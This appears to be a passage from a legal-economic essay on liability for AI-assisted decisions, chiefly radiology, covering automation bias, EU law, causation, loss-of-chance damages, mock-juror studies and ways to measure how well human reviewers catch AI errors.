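*Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules* (Obidzinski and Oytana, 2025) analyzes how liability for harm should be divided between the user of an AI system and its manufacturer when the user may trust the system too much. The law sets the share of any harm that the user pays, α, and the manufacturer pays the rest. The manufacturer, a monopolist, chooses the system's accuracy and price. The user decides whether to buy it, sees its prediction, and chooses how much effort to put into their own judgment.

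The AI might predict that a patient has a disease, for example, while the doctor's effort goes into finding out whether this patient would benefit from treatment. A doctor who learns that treatment would do no good withholds it, which also prevents harm if the diagnosis was wrong. Let c be that harm, v the chance that a patient with the disease would benefit, and q the chance that the AI is right. The user should keep working until the cost of a little more effort equals

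(1 − q) × (1 − v) × c

What the user actually weighs that cost against is

α × (1 − perceived q) × (1 − v) × c

Automation bias affects the user's perceived q. Suppose that the AI is wrong 10% of the time but the user believes it is wrong 2% of the time, that the harm is $100,000 and that half of patients would benefit. At the margin, effort is worth $5,000 by the first expression, but the user values it at only $1,000, even if the user pays for all the harm. If the law cuts the user's share to 70%, the user's valuation falls to $700.

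Without automation bias, the best rule makes the user fully liable. The user will then pay more for a more accurate AI, which gives the manufacturer the right incentive to improve it. With the bias, what users will pay depends on a mistaken belief about how much an improvement helps. If they overestimate the benefit, the manufacturer spends too much on accuracy, and making it bear some of the liability reduces that spending. If they underestimate the benefit, the manufacturer spends too little, and sharing liability might help or make things worse.

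Obidzinski and Oytana leave open which of these is more common. But perceived accuracy can't exceed 100%, so a user who believes that a 90% accurate system is right 98% of the time can notice only two of the ten percentage points by which it could still improve. On average, people who overrate an already good system must therefore underestimate further improvements. In the extreme case where they hardly notice improvements, the model implies that sharing liability with the manufacturer makes the AI more accurate, because the manufacturer then pays for errors its customers don't expect, but also reduces the user's effort. Sharing is then the better rule if the manufacturer can raise accuracy cheaply, and the worse one if it has nearly reached the limit of what it can do.

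The model fits AI review imperfectly because its user investigates something other than the AI's prediction. The user also buys the system and can afford to pay for the harm, which describes a hospital better than a radiologist on its staff. The argument for "user liability" here is therefore mostly about deployers, and it doesn't support making individual employees pay.

### Htin's three duties

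Htin proposes one duty for deployers, one for developers and one they share. A deployer would be negligent if it put a person in the loop without designing the work for human abilities. It might have to make judges write down their reasoning before they see a risk score, show reviewers when the system is uncertain, and train them on its failures. He gives the example of the 2021 Sriwijaya Air crash, in which the pilots didn't notice for several minutes that the automatic throttle had malfunctioned.

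He would also make it a breach to use an opaque system in high-stakes work without aids such as maps of the data that influenced its output. That goes too far, because under the Hand formula a feature is required only if it helps reviewers catch enough additional errors to justify its cost. Warnings about particular uncertain outputs did help doctors in one experiment, but a heatmap can make a wrong answer more convincing.

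Developers would be presumed negligent whenever their system caused harm that nobody could explain. They could rebut the presumption by showing that they had followed a recognised standard, such as the risk management framework of the US standards agency NIST. The presumption would help victims who can't see inside the system, but the rebuttal would reward good paperwork even when people can't check the system. *The T.J. Hooper* suggests a better rule, under which compliance counts as evidence of care but not as proof.

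The strongest of the three proposals would require both deployers and developers to monitor their systems after release and report serious failures to a central database. Developers can often fix software with a download, so the burden is small, and once other companies have reported a fault, nobody can plausibly call it unforeseeable. However, the database won't provide the error rate unless it records how often people used the system.

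### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act makes some of these duties law for "high-risk" systems, which the European Commission has estimated to be 5% to 15% of AI systems on the market. Article 14 requires developers to design them so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes being able to interpret the output, override it and stop the system. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Someone who uses AI only in a personal capacity isn't a deployer, so a person driving their own car has no deployer's duties under the act.

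Neither article sets a minimum time per output or a catch rate. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that even the developer's duty to make reviewers aware of automation bias will be hard to enforce. Proving that bias distorted a decision requires knowing what an unbiased reviewer would have decided, and often nobody knows. They want the technical standards that will add detail to the act to refer to current research on how people work with AI. The standards could then cover caseloads and reading orders, which the act leaves out.

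The act as adopted in 2024 applied these duties to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, and to those in regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. A claimant who relies on either article therefore has to show which timetable applied to the system on the day of the injury.

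The new Product Liability Directive may matter more to an injured person. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. It treats software as a product, so someone injured by defective AI can claim from the manufacturer without proving negligence. Htin highlights a presumption that helps victims when the technology is too complex for them to explain how it caused the harm. They must still show that the product was likely defective or that the defect likely caused the injury. Courts must also presume a defect if a product doesn't meet a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, so a system that reviewers can't override might count as defective because it breaches Article 14.

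Under the directive, a European manufacturer also can't reduce what it owes a victim by blaming a careless reviewer. If a defect and somebody else's mistake, such as a radiologist's, together injure a patient, the manufacturer owes the patient full compensation and can then try to recover part of it from the other person. In the *Benavides* case in Florida, by contrast, Tesla's share of the compensation was a third.

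The directive doesn't cover claims that a deployer or reviewer was negligent, so national law still governs them. The Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make claims based on fault easier, but Obidzinski and Oytana note that it withdrew the proposal in February 2025.

### Would reviewers take less care?

Moving liability away from reviewers could make them less careful. In the model, cutting users' share of liability to 70% directly reduced how much they valued extra effort. Their effort would recover only if they also came to believe that the AI was wrong at least 2.9% of the time instead of 2%. The experiments on accountability also suggest this, since people who had to answer for their performance verified more.

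Shifting liability to the developer is less likely to make employees review carelessly, because most of them don't pay damages now. If liability moves from a hospital to a developer, the radiologist's incentives change only through the hospital, which might spend less on training or audits. The danger is greater with reviewers who would otherwise pay damages out of their own pockets, such as drivers and lawyers in small firms.

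Courts can also make the developer pay more while still holding careless reviewers liable. Suppose reviewers and their employers pay for harm when the review was careless, and the developer pays for harm from errors that get through a careful review. In the worked example, careful review left $62 of expected harm per output. The developer would pay that amount, and so would have a reason to halve the error rate if doing so cost less than about $31 per output. Reviewers would still have a strong reason to be careful, because carelessness would shift the liability back to them and their employers.

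This rule depends on being able to tell careful reviews from careless ones. Obidzinski and Oytana assume that courts can't observe a user's effort, which is why their model divides liability by percentage instead. If they are right, the worry that reviewers will take less care is serious. It would be much less serious if deployers measured how many planted errors each reviewer caught.

Researchers could also test the worry directly with an experiment. They could tell some reviewers that they or their employer would bear the cost of a missed error, tell others that the developer would, and compare how many errors each group caught and how many correct outputs each wrongly rejected. The system would need to make errors about as rarely as real ones do, and the reviewers would need to work full shifts, because an hour in a laboratory is weak evidence of how people behave after their thousandth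 approval.

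## How can a court tell whether careful review would have caught the error?

A patient who proves that a radiologist was careless can still lose, because negligence also requires causation. The patient has to show that careful review would probably have prevented the harm, so the court has to work out what a careful reading would have found.

Whether a reviewer was careless is a separate question from whether careful review would have caught the error. A radiologist who approves a scan without opening it is careless, but if the tumour was too faint for anyone to see, opening the scan would have changed nothing. Another radiologist may search the scan properly and still miss a tumour that nine in ten colleagues would have found, and may have done nothing wrong.

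### Careful review with or without the AI

Of the cancers that the AI tool missed, the median reader in the Nottingham experiment found 71% when working alone and 39% when using the tool. The legal threshold is 50%, so the choice between these figures can decide a case. Suppose a radiologist glances for two seconds at a mammogram on which the AI has marked nothing, approves it and misses a cancer. A careful reader working alone would probably have found the cancer, but one who saw the same empty result probably would not have.

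The court should ask what would have happened if only the careless act, here the two-second glance, had been different. A careful reading would have taken place at the same workstation with the same AI result, so the right figure is 39%, and the claim against the radiologist fails. Using 71% would hold the radiologist liable for the AI's influence, which would have affected a careful colleague too.

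The 71% figure fits a different complaint, that the hospital should have had its radiologists read each scan before seeing the AI's result. Even then it may be too high, because those radiologists would see the result afterwards and might change their minds. In the Milan experiment, radiologists who had graded a scan correctly switched to the AI's wrong grade about a third of the time. If the hospital's radiologists also changed their minds about a third of the cancers they had found, the 71% would fall to about 47%, and the claim against the hospital would fail too. They would probably change their minds less often, since the Milan suggestions were wrong by only one grade.

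Unfortunately, this reasoning means that the more an AI system misleads careful reviewers, the harder it is to win a case against a careless one.

Neither figure can settle a particular case, so a patient needs evidence about her own scan. The test by Taib and colleagues included only 14 missed cancers, so the median reader's true catch rate could be anywhere from about 45% to 88% working alone, and from about 19% to 64% with the tool. Both ranges include 50%. An average also hides how much the cancers differ. If every reader would catch ten of the 14 and none would catch the other four, the average is 71%, but each patient's own chance is either 100% or zero.

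### Damages for a lost chance

Under the ordinary rule, a patient who proves a more than 50% chance that careful treatment would have saved them recovers full damages, and otherwise recovers nothing. Under the loss-of-chance rule, the patient instead recovers a share of the damages proportional to the chance that the negligence took away.

The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court adopted the rule in *Matsuyama v. Birnbaum* (2008). Kimiyoshi Matsuyama complained of stomach trouble for years, and his doctor treated it as reflux and other minor conditions without ordering the tests that would have settled the diagnosis. Matsuyama had stomach cancer, and he died. The jury found that he had a 37.5% chance of survival when the doctor was first negligent, valued the full loss at $875,000, and awarded his family 37.5% of that, or $328,125. Under the ordinary rule, they would have received nothing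 for his death, and the court objected that this rule protects doctors from liability for whole groups of very sick patients.

Pressman (2026), in *Probabilistic Tort Law*, counts 24 states that use some version of the loss-of-chance rule. Maryland does not use it, and Aziz (2026) describes a family there whose claim over a delayed cancer diagnosis failed because the patient's chance of survival was not above 50% to begin with. Nebraska's top court also declined to adopt the rule in a suit against an imaging practice, but it let the patient seek damages under the ordinary standard (Justia, *Cohan v. Medical Imaging Consultants*, 2017). New Mexico accepts the rule but still requires a patient to show actual physical harm (Bloomberg Law, *New Mexico Leukemia Patient Fails to Revive Loss-of-Chance Claim*, 2025).

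Most courts that award damages for a lost chance subtract the patient's risk of death under careful treatment from the risk under the treatment they got. Simons (2023), in *Lost Chance of a Better Medical Outcome*, argues that this pays too little once the patient has died. If negligence raised the risk from 30% to 45%, subtraction gives 15% of full damages. But negligence caused 15 of every 45 deaths among patients treated this way, so Simons would award a third of full damages.

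AI review adds another uncertain step, because finding a cancer doesn't guarantee a cure. Suppose a patient has a 20% risk of death if the radiologist finds her cancer now and a 50% risk if not. The radiologist approves the scan without looking, she dies, and full damages are $1 million. These numbers are assumed, except for the catch rates.

| Careful reader would have been | Catch rate | Risk of death with careful review | Chance that carelessness caused the death | Award by subtraction | Award by Simons's method |
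|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using the AI | 39% | 38.3% | 23% | $117,000 | $234,000 |
| Working alone | 71% | 28.7% | 43% | $213,000 | $426,000 |

Under the ordinary rule, a court would award no damages in either row. Even the 71% catch rate isn't enough, because some patients die after a radiologist finds their cancer and others survive a miss. On these numbers, careful review would have to catch the cancer more than 83% of the time for the patient to receive damages.

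A dissenting judge in Washington State objected that lost-chance awards rest on conjecture (Justia, *Mohr v. Grantham (Dissent)*). The figures in the table are certainly shaky. But the ordinary rule needs an estimate too, and a small error in it can turn a full award into nothing, but would change a loss-of-chance award only slightly.

The rule is also narrow. Massachusetts limited its decision to medical negligence, and Pressman says this is the usual limit. A client whose lawyer cited an invented case, or a pedestrian hit by a car whose driver wasn't watching, will normally face the all-or-nothing test. Pressman wants courts to use partial damages in every kind of injury case, including those where the plaintiff now recovers in full. A hospital whose negligence was 71% likely to have caused the harm would then pay 71% of the loss. Simons leaves open whether the rule should extend beyond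 medicine. He rejects the common explanation that the lost chance is itself the injury, pointing out that a speeding driver would then owe money to everyone the car narrowly missed.

### Hindsight

Experts and jurors usually look at a missed tumour after somebody has told them where it is. This can lead to hindsight bias, the tendency to think, once the outcome is known, that it was easier to foresee or detect than it was. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes Leonard Berlin, a radiologist who wrote widely about malpractice, who observed that jurors who can see the lesion themselves are hard to persuade that a trained radiologist should be excused for missing it.

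Researchers can measure the bias by having radiologists reread old scans without knowing what happened next. For *Potential Contribution of Computer-aided Detection to the Sensitivity of Screening Mammography* (2000), Warren Burhenne and colleagues collected 427 earlier mammograms from women whose cancer was found at a later screening. Radiologists who knew about the cancer could see it on 286 of them (67%). Panels of radiologists who read the scans blind judged that only 115 (27%) called for a recall. If an expert witness assumed that a careful radiologist would have reported every cancer visible in hindsight, the witness would therefore be wrong in about 60% of those 286 cases.

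Hindsight bias makes the radiologist look careless and makes it seem certain that careful review would have caught the error. An expert can avoid much of this bias by reading the scan in a batch of others before learning what the case is about. In an AI case, the expert should also see whatever the AI displayed, because otherwise the reading would test only what a radiologist would find without AI.

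### How mock jurors judge a missed finding

Michael Bernstein, a psychologist at Brown University, and colleagues have tested how the AI's answer changes people's verdicts. In their 2025 experiment, more than 1,300 people read about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer, and decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the share who sided with the patient:

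| What participants learned about the AI | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI involved | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI missed it too, and 1% of its all-clears are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it, but 50% of its alerts are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Participants judged the radiologist more harshly for overruling a correct AI system. If the radiologist and the AI both missed the abnormality, the AI's miss made no reliable difference to their judgment unless they learned how rarely the AI was wrong when it reported nothing abnormal. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, Bernstein suggests that people tend to think of AI as magic, and that learning its error rates corrects this.

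Knowing an AI's error rate doesn't always lead people to the right verdict, though. In the brain-bleed case, participants who knew that half of the AI's alerts were false were about as lenient as those whose version didn't mention an AI. But an alert that is right half the time is a strong reason to look again. The patient was about to receive a drug that makes bleeding worse, so under the Hand formula even an expensive second look would have been worthwhile.

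The 2026 experiment, described in *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, kept the brain bleed and the correct AI alert but varied whether the radiologist first read the scan without the AI. It had 282 participants. When the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the alert, 74.7% found a breach of duty, compared with 52.9% when the radiologist read it without the AI and then again with the alert. The lower figure is close to the result with no AI in the earlier experiment, as AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) notes.

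The researchers suggest in AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* that jurors may reward the deliberate process of reading twice and see a single reading as passive deference to the AI. The deference explanation seems odd, because the radiologist who read once had overruled the AI. Perhaps participants thought two readings showed more effort than one. In both versions the radiologist dismissed a correct alert, and the extra reading did not help the patient.

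Reading twice is still good practice if it catches more errors, and it may be practical. Conti, Capetti and colleagues (2026), in *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*, note that radiologists in the Swedish MASAI trial looked at each mammogram first without the AI's marks and then with them. The trial still reduced the total number of readings, though not necessarily the time they took.

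Participants in these experiments judged breach, not causation. They decided after reading a short scenario, without hearing experts or deliberating with other jurors. The 2026 experiment also did not test whether reading twice protects a radiologist when the AI misses the finding, which is when an independent reading is most valuable.

### The pressure to agree with the AI

A radiologist who reads these results as legal advice would follow up on everything the AI marks. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, says in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you." He adds that the extra follow-up subjects patients to anxiety and unnecessary tests.

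Suppose there is one chance in 2,000 that a mark the radiologist thinks harmless is a cancer, and that missing it would do $1 million of harm. The expected harm is $500. If a follow-up test costs $600, the radiologist should dismiss the mark under the Hand formula. But the radiologist doesn't pay the $600, and dismissing the mark carries a small risk of a lawsuit, which the AI's mark would make harder to defend. Ordering the test is therefore safer for the radiologist, even though it is worse for everyone else.

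The verdicts give radiologists much less reason to search scans where the AI has marked nothing. If they miss something on such a scan, the AI's all-clear doesn't hurt their defence, and a low error rate may help it. Yet the Nottingham readers' performance fell most on these scans. A radiologist who worked only to avoid blame would order too many tests on marked scans and search too little on the rest.

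Replacing jurors with experts might not remove the pressure to accept AI advice. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, asked 2,808 people to judge a doctor whose cancer patient was harmed after a choice of chemotherapy dose. They included German doctors because German courts rely heavily on medical experts. When the AI recommended the standard dose, the German doctors rated the reasonableness of accepting its advice 6.0 out of 7 and of rejecting it 5.3. Laypeople in both countries showed a similar gap. When the AI recommended an unusual dose, accepting and rejecting its advice received similar ratings. Some of the lower rating for rejecting standard advice is fair, because that doctor also departed from standard care. Everyone leaned towards calling the decision reasonable, so the pressure is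 moderate.

This is hard to judge partly because the court sees only the AI warning that the reviewer mistakenly dismissed. If a radiologist dismissed 200 of the AI's marks on scans last year and 198 were false alarms, the jury should know that, along with how many false alarms other radiologists followed up.

### Planted errors

A deployer can measure a reviewer's catch rate by slipping outputs with known errors into the ordinary work and withdrawing them before they do harm. Airports similarly insert images of fictional weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) used the method in a laboratory, giving six radiologists 90 chest X-rays. They made the AI's result wrong on 12, including four on which it wrongly reported no abnormality.

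Four such errors can help show whether a group is vulnerable, but they are weak evidence about one person. A reviewer with a true catch rate of 70% would catch two or fewer of the four about a third of the time. Catching 70 of 100 planted errors would put the true rate between about 60% and 78%. If one output in 100 contains a planted error, a reviewer would have to check 10,000 outputs to encounter 100 of them. A moderator who judges 1,400 posts a day would do that in just over a week, but a radiologist who reads 50 scans a day would need 200 working days.

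Planting errors more often than the AI makes them would speed up the test but overstate the share a reviewer normally catches, because people catch a larger share of targets when targets are common. The planted errors also have to be as hard to spot as real ones. A hospital could use old scans on which the AI missed a cancer. These make a better test than scans on which the AI found a cancer and its mark was deleted, because cancers that AI finds are probably easier to see than those it misses.

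A reviewer's score helps with causation because it shows what that person usually catches under the deployer's real conditions, but a good score doesn't prove that the reviewer was careful on the day in question. Scores also help a court assess the deployer. If every reviewer scores 30%, the problem is probably the job the deployer gave them.

### Logs of time and overrides

A log of review times can show that a reviewer barely looked at the output, for example if they approved it after one second. It is much weaker evidence that a longer review was careful. RSNA reports that in Gommers's experiment, AI support changed where radiologists looked, but there was no evidence that it changed how long they took. A log of reading times would therefore have shown almost nothing about this change.

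Overrides can be stronger evidence if the deployer knows the system's error rate. Suppose a system is wrong once in 100 outputs and a careful reviewer catches 69% of the errors. Over 1,000 outputs, that reviewer should correct about seven. The chance of correcting none is about one in a thousand, so a reviewer who has approved 1,000 outputs in a row almost certainly isn't reviewing them that carefully. Over 100 outputs, a careful reviewer would correct none about half the time, so 100 approvals in a row wouldn't show carelessness. A reviewer could also reject a few outputs at random to appear careful, so the deployer has to check whether the rejected outputs were wrong.

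The most useful entry may be an opinion that the reviewer records before seeing the AI's, because it shows what the reviewer found unaided, which the court would otherwise have to estimate from averages. If a radiologist marked the tumour and then withdrew the mark when the AI found nothing, the court knows that an unaided reading had found it. If the radiologist recorded a clear scan before seeing the AI's result, the AI's failure to flag the tumour can't explain why the radiologist missed it.

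### Asking other reviewers to read the same case

The most direct test is to give the same output to other competent reviewers. Suppose 20 radiologists each read 100 scans, including the disputed one, with the AI's results displayed as they were originally. At half a minute per scan and $4 a minute, this costs $4,000, which is little compared with a malpractice claim. If 14 of the 20 find the cancer, careful review would probably have found it too. (If the true detection rate for that scan were only 50%, 14 or more would find the cancer about 6% of the time.) If only three find it, the patient has a weak case on causation and little reason to call the radiologist careless.

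A second group could read the scans without the AI. The two groups' answers can differ sharply. In the Nottingham experiment, most readers would have recalled one healthy woman when working alone, but few would have when using the tool. If 15 of 20 readers find a missed cancer alone and only eight find it with the AI, the evidence suggests that the order of reading, which the hospital or developer controls, contributed to the miss.

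The panel should be neutral, because a lawyer who could commission five panels and show the jury only the most favorable one would produce no useful evidence and might mislead the court. The readers will know they are being tested, which may make them more careful than a radiologist at the end of a shift, but a panel is still much better than an expert who has already seen the answer.

The method suits other kinds of review too. For example, twenty moderators could judge the same post under the same time limit. Re-creating a crash is harder, as the Tempe police found, because a driver who knows a pedestrian is coming will look for one.

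### The objection that records invite surveillance and lawsuits

Managers can use a log of every second and every override to speed reviewers up or to punish the slowest. Reviewers who expect a lawyer to read the log may also write their entries with the lawyer in mind. In *Carroll Towing*, Judge Hand counted the bargee's loss of freedom as part of the burden of keeping him aboard. Constant monitoring also limits reviewers' freedom, so it should count as part of the burden of keeping the log.

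Hospitals also have a selfish reason not to measure how often reviewers catch errors. If an audit finds a 30% catch rate, the next plaintiff can use it as evidence, while a hospital that never checked can say it didn't know. Records may give a reviewer a defence under the rule that Cooter and Porat propose for lapses, but most courts don't allow that defence.

Avoiding records won't keep hospitals out of court, however. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* cites Berlin's finding that in Cook County, Illinois, the first lawsuit over ultrasound came more than ten years after the technology arrived, while the first over MRI came after four. Without records, lawsuits over AI depend on hindsight and jurors' impressions of the technology, which can hurt a careful radiologist as easily as a careless one.

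American states generally keep a hospital's internal peer-review records out of malpractice trials so that doctors will discuss their mistakes honestly. States could protect an individual reviewer's scores on planted errors in the same way, while still letting the patient see the group's catch rate and the log of her own scan. A deployer would then have less reason to fear testing its reviewers. If it still refused to run these tests, which cost little, a court could let the jury assume that the missing figures would have helped the patient's case.
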